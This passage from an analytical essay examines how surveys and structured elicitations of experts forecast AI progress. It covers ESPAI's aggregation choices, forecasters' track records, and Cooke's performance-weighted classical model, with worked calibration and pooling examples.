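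The two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid. Her answer is 23%, although she gives rapid progress no chance. The expected share equals the probability of the scenario only under special conditions, for example if all the panelists are sure to agree on which scenario occurred. Panelists could also pick the rapid scenario as the closest match even if some of the things it included, such as prize-worthy novels and new cures for cancer, had not happened. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

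### Do AI researchers have predictive expertise?

Morgan's hardest condition to meet is that someone must be able to make informative forecasts on the topic. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting. They also note that subject experts often forecast poorly, citing a 2021 paper on technology forecasts that Morgan co-authored.

The first ESPAI is old enough for a partial check. In 2016 the respondents' combined forecast gave even odds of AI writing good high-school essays by 2026, a few years too late, since language models could do so by 2023. But when AI Impacts repeated the task questions in 2022 and 2023, the forecasts were later for 15 of the 18 tasks it compared with 2016.

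ESPAI counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could carry it out within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration can therefore prove that a forecast was too late. If the forecast date passes without a demonstration, the forecast may still have been right, since a lab might have had the ability and never used it. Anyone who scores ESPAI from public results will therefore tend to find more forecasts that were too late than too early.

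Short-range forecasts with measurable outcomes avoid this problem. For 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises them. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. This pattern fits Morgan's view that outcomes become harder to predict as they depend more on human behaviour, though it covers only one year. The forecasters were also self-selected, and skill at predicting scores a year ahead may not extend to events decades away.

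LEAP's experts made worse forecasts about a coding benchmark. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed, though the median expert had expected that to take about five years. Later scores could be lower because the problems change over time.

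In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This suggests that knowledge of AI helped more than general forecasting skill. But anyone inclined to expect fast progress will score well when progress is fast, and 18 months is too short to distinguish that inclination from skill.

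In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI, given a list of mathematical problems that had stayed open for many years (the Millennium Prize problems were its example), could solve one of them "without more input from humans". Grace, Stewart and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, by around 2050, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, came in November 2026, three years after the survey.

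Whether the proof strictly meets the milestone depends on how much people contributed to it, because the milestone excludes further human input. The forecast also gave a 50% chance of success by 2050, so one early success does not refute it. Still, three years instead of 27 is a large error on a question about technical capability, the kind of question AI researchers should have been most likely to get right.

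LEAP's experts answered an easier version in 2025, on whether AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Their median answer was 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%. The event has since happened, so an answer of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, 81% gets 0.04 and 30% gets 0.49, where 0 is perfect. A single question cannot show whether the experts who scored better knew more or were just more optimistic.

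### What a probability leaves out

Another objection to these surveys is that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. In ESPAI 2023, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5%, which does not show that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The median also weights the answer of a researcher who has worked through the arguments the same as that of one who cannot remember thinking about the subject.

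Grace answers in the *FAQ* that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already acting on some view of the future. AI Impacts argues that, without trustworthy models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses. Grace does not claim that the respondents' guesses are very precise, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis.

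This is a good reason to ask researchers for their views, but not to ask them only for numbers. Replacing the numbers with words like "likely" would not help, because people understand such words so differently. Morgan's interviews collect experts' reasons along with their probabilities, and ESPAI does a little of this by asking a random subset of respondents open-ended questions. Some of them wrote about catastrophes other than extinction, which helped AI Impacts learn that its 5% might not mean what headline writers took it to mean.

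## Combining the answers or showing the disagreement

The organisers can publish each expert's distribution side by side or merge them into one, which analysts call aggregation. Morgan thinks it is generally better to display the range of judgments. If experts rely on very different models of the science, the merged distribution may not represent anyone's view. In the climate interviews, some scientists gave interquartile ranges that did not overlap. Averaging two such distributions can put the median in the gap between the ranges, where neither scientist thinks the true value is likely to be.

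*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly argues that large differences between experts may reveal schools of thought, so it may be better to work out how each judgment would affect the decision than to combine the judgments.

Individual answers can also give a very different impression from a consensus statement. Morgan's example is a set of interviews about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, might collapse. He advises the IPCC to question the members of each author team individually before they begin a joint judgment.

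One reason to combine experts' answers is practical. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a health economics paper, points out that a larger model often needs a single distribution for each input. If other parts of the model are also uncertain, running it separately for each expert can produce more scenarios than a decision maker can use.

### Merged inputs in a non-linear model

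Morgan is stricter about distributions that will be used in a non-linear model (one whose output is not just a weighted sum of its inputs), and says analysts should definitely not combine them.

In an invented example, a model multiplies two quantities, x and y. Expert A is sure that x = 1 and y = 10, and expert B is sure that x = 10 and y = 1, so both expect xy to be 10. An analyst who pools their answers for each quantity gives x an even chance of being 1 or 10, and does the same for y. If the analyst then treats x and y as independent, the mean of the product is 30.25, and the product has a 25% chance of being 1 and a 25% chance of being 100, although both experts rule out those results.

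Averaging whole distributions for a single input does not cause this error. Suppose the model only squares x, and the two experts put x at 1 and 10. The pooled distribution gives the output an even chance of being 1 or 100, with a mean of 50.5, which is also the average of the two experts' separate results. Averaging the experts' numbers before squaring would give the wrong answer, 5.5², or 30.25.

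In the first case, pooling x and y separately loses the connection between each expert's answers. An analyst can keep that connection by running the model once with each expert's full set of answers and then averaging the outputs. Morgan's rule is therefore broader than it needs to be to prevent this error, though his objection that an average may represent nobody still applies to the averaged outputs.

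### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology and Resources for the Future, has made the strongest case for merging experts' answers. His "classical model" tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. Cooke (2007) opposes having experts negotiate an agreement, arguing that they come to agree through the scientific method itself and that an elicitation cannot pre-empt that process.

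The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say these questions should come from the experts' own field and resemble the questions of interest. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores do not predict how well they will do in their field.

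For every question, the expert usually gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, and the true value should fall in them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the N true values that did fall in each. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical supplement on the method, measures the mismatch as

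2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large. Analysts calculate it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, an approximation that improves as the number of seed questions grows. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. The mismatch is 0.89 and the score is about 0.83. An overconfident expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 has a mismatch of 15 and a score of about 0.002.

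An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. The analyst sets a background range for each question that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true value, usually with an extra 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the share of that range that lies in the expert's i-th interval, and the background is uniform, the information score for the question is

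Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ).

The expert's overall information score is the average of their scores across questions. Narrower intervals raise the score, and doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The merged distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives this distribution the best combined score on the seed questions. A badly calibrated expert cannot get a high weight by giving narrow ranges because, as Colson and Cooke note, information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

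In one application, nine experts estimated how much species carried by ships had damaged fishing and other benefits of the U.S. Great Lakes. Their 13 seed questions asked for 2006 figures, such as the weight of fish landed, that government agencies had not yet published. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. An equal-weight average of the nine distributions scored 0.044, while a performance-weighted average, which used only two of the experts, scored 0.928. The two averages had similar medians for the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

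### How well performance weights work

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies done after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Only 140 of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. This is strong evidence that professional standing does not guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

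To avoid testing the weights on the same questions used to set them, the team repeatedly calculated weights from 80% of a study's seed questions and scored the results on the other 20%. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be about 1.8 in 10 million.

The advantage of performance weights came from their narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the calibration score averaged 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. A decision maker who mainly fears extreme outcomes might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

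Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. The plain average of the experts' medians typically had errors 1.46 times as large as the median of the equal-weight distribution, and 1.65 times as large as the median of the performance-weighted one. The two distributions therefore cut the error by about 32% and 39%, so most of the gain came from averaging whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. The comparison also favours performance weights, because it includes the questions used to set them.

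Averaging experts' percentiles can produce a range that none of them considers likely. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which lies outside both. Averaging the distributions instead spreads the probability across both experts' ranges.

Weighting experts by performance would be pointless if their scores differed only by luck. To test whether they did, the team shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts therefore did consistently better than others on the seed questions, but this does not show that they would also do better on the questions of interest. An expert who was tired throughout the interview,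 for example, would also do consistently badly.

The weights can also change greatly depending on which seed questions the analysts use. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When weights were calculated from subsets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight under at least one subset. Seven of those eight received all the weight under some subsets and none under others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results validate the method rather than any specific set of weights.

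In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the standard version of the method gave all the weight to one expert. They explain that in such cases, adding other experts usually would not have improved the score. But a merged distribution based on one expert shows only that expert's view, which defeats Morgan's purpose in covering every school of thought.

Much of this evidence comes from the method's own developers, who judge it by the scores it is designed to improve. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, compare the classical model with two other established protocols, IDEA and SHELF, in which experts discuss the questions. They know of no experiment large enough to show which protocol works best. The evidence supports weighting experts by performance rather than equally when good seed questions exist, but it does not show that a merged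 distribution should replace the individual ones.

### From three answers to one date in ESPAI

ESPAI meets neither camp's standards. Its published curves merge the respondents' views, which Morgan advises against, and it has no seed questions for weighting the respondents' answers. Cooke and colleagues also discourage mailing questionnaires to large groups of experts to measure uncertainty, and they distinguish such surveys sharply from structured expert judgment.

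The survey's timelines still depend on how the organisers combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to find out how much. AI Impacts had fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points, then taken the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year.

The gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but generally not three. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points. This corrected the individual curves but hardly changed the average.

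Other choices mattered more. Adamczewski combined the answers about HLMI (tasks) with those about FAOL (occupations), weighting the two questions equally. For each year, the new curve shows the median respondent's probability instead of the mean. The table compares the results.

| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
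| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL median in this table is slightly earlier than the published 2116.

Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from combining the questions. When Adamczewski analysed each question separately, the new method gave a median year very similar to the published one. Calculating the exact share that comes from combining them would require a curve that combined the questions but kept the mean, which Adamczewski does not report.

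The switch to medians has a clearer effect on the later dates. If the analyst had combined the questions using means, the 80% point would have fallen between 2110 and 2843. With medians, it falls in 2103, before that range, so combining the questions cannot explain the earlier date.

Means and medians differ because the answers are unevenly distributed. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many respondents give probabilities close to 0 and many others give probabilities close to 1. A mean near the middle would describe few of them, which is Morgan's objection. The median is less affected by extreme answers, but when opinion is split, a small change in the groups' sizes can move it from one group to the other.

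Combining HLMI and FAOL has a similar weakness, because the combined date, 2073, is not an answer to either question. Adamczewski defends combining them because readers will pick a single headline anyway. Of seven articles citing the survey that reported at least one of the two results, six gave only HLMI, the earlier date. Grace and colleagues had also already merged the fixed-year and fixed-probability versions of each question. This is a fair point about consistency, but a combined date hides the gap of more than 60 years between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions, which is a finding in itself.

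### Averaging small probabilities

The choice of average matters especially for unlikely events. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%, which have an arithmetic mean of 5.5%. If the first expert changes the 1% to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%, even though that expert now thinks the event is a tenth as likely.

The geometric mean of odds responds more strongly. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n experts, and converts the result back to a probability. For 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The square root of their product is about 0.0335, or a probability of 3.2%. For 0.1% and 10%, the odds are 1/999 and 1/9, and the resulting probability is about 1.0%.

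This method suits experts whose extreme probabilities can be taken literally. If an expert says 0.1% out of overconfidence, the method gives that mistake too much influence. Adamczewski could not apply it directly to ESPAI's timelines because many answers were exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero can pull the average to zero. Analysts can first cap extreme answers at chosen limits, but the choice of limits greatly affects the result. With limits of 10% and 90%, the geometric method roughly reproduced ESPAI's arithmetic means.

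### What a survey should publish

A survey should show how widely its respondents differ. In Adamczewski's combined curve, the median probability of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. By 2103, the middle half range from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions rather than from disagreement between people, so the organisers should also show the spread for each wording separately.

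AI Impacts' earlier charts included a 95% confidence interval around the mean curve, which casual readers could mistake for the range of opinion. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the mean, and it is narrow because thousands of people answered. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

For a short summary, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of one median year. This is better, but it still leaves out the disagreement. The range of the middle half of the answers for one year would give a policymaker more information. Organisers should also publish the anonymised answers and their code so that others can test different averages. Adamczewski has released code that does this, and AI Impacts plans to use it for future rounds.

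### Could short-term AI questions serve as seeds?

Organisers could ask researchers to forecast benchmark scores, training costs or company revenues a year ahead, then score the forecasts against the true values. They could get answers sooner by asking about evaluations that laboratories have run but not yet published. Colson and Cooke recommend unpublished data and forthcoming reports as sources of seed questions.

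But the calibration score assumes that each true value falls in its interval independently of the others, and many AI measures depend on the same pace of progress. An unexpectedly fast year could push ten benchmark scores above an expert's 95th percentiles at once, and the formula would count one misjudgment as ten. Organisers could reduce this problem by mixing topics and collecting seed questions over several years, including slower ones.

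Seed questions would also lengthen the survey. Most of the studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed used about ten, and experts gave at least three percentiles for each, while the median ESPAI respondent spent 16 minutes on the entire questionnaire. It would be more practical to start with a smaller panel of interviewed researchers. Weighting them by reputation would be a poor shortcut, because a review of six expert panels in other fields found that experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance.

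Colson and Cooke warn that people will reject the weights if they do not believe that the seed questions test the relevant ability, and many may doubt that predicting next year's benchmark scores tests the ability to predict HLMI. Organisers could begin by publishing the timelines of well-calibrated and badly calibrated researchers separately, without weighting anyone. If the two groups gave similar dates, the weights would matter little. If not, interviewers could ask both groups for their reasons.
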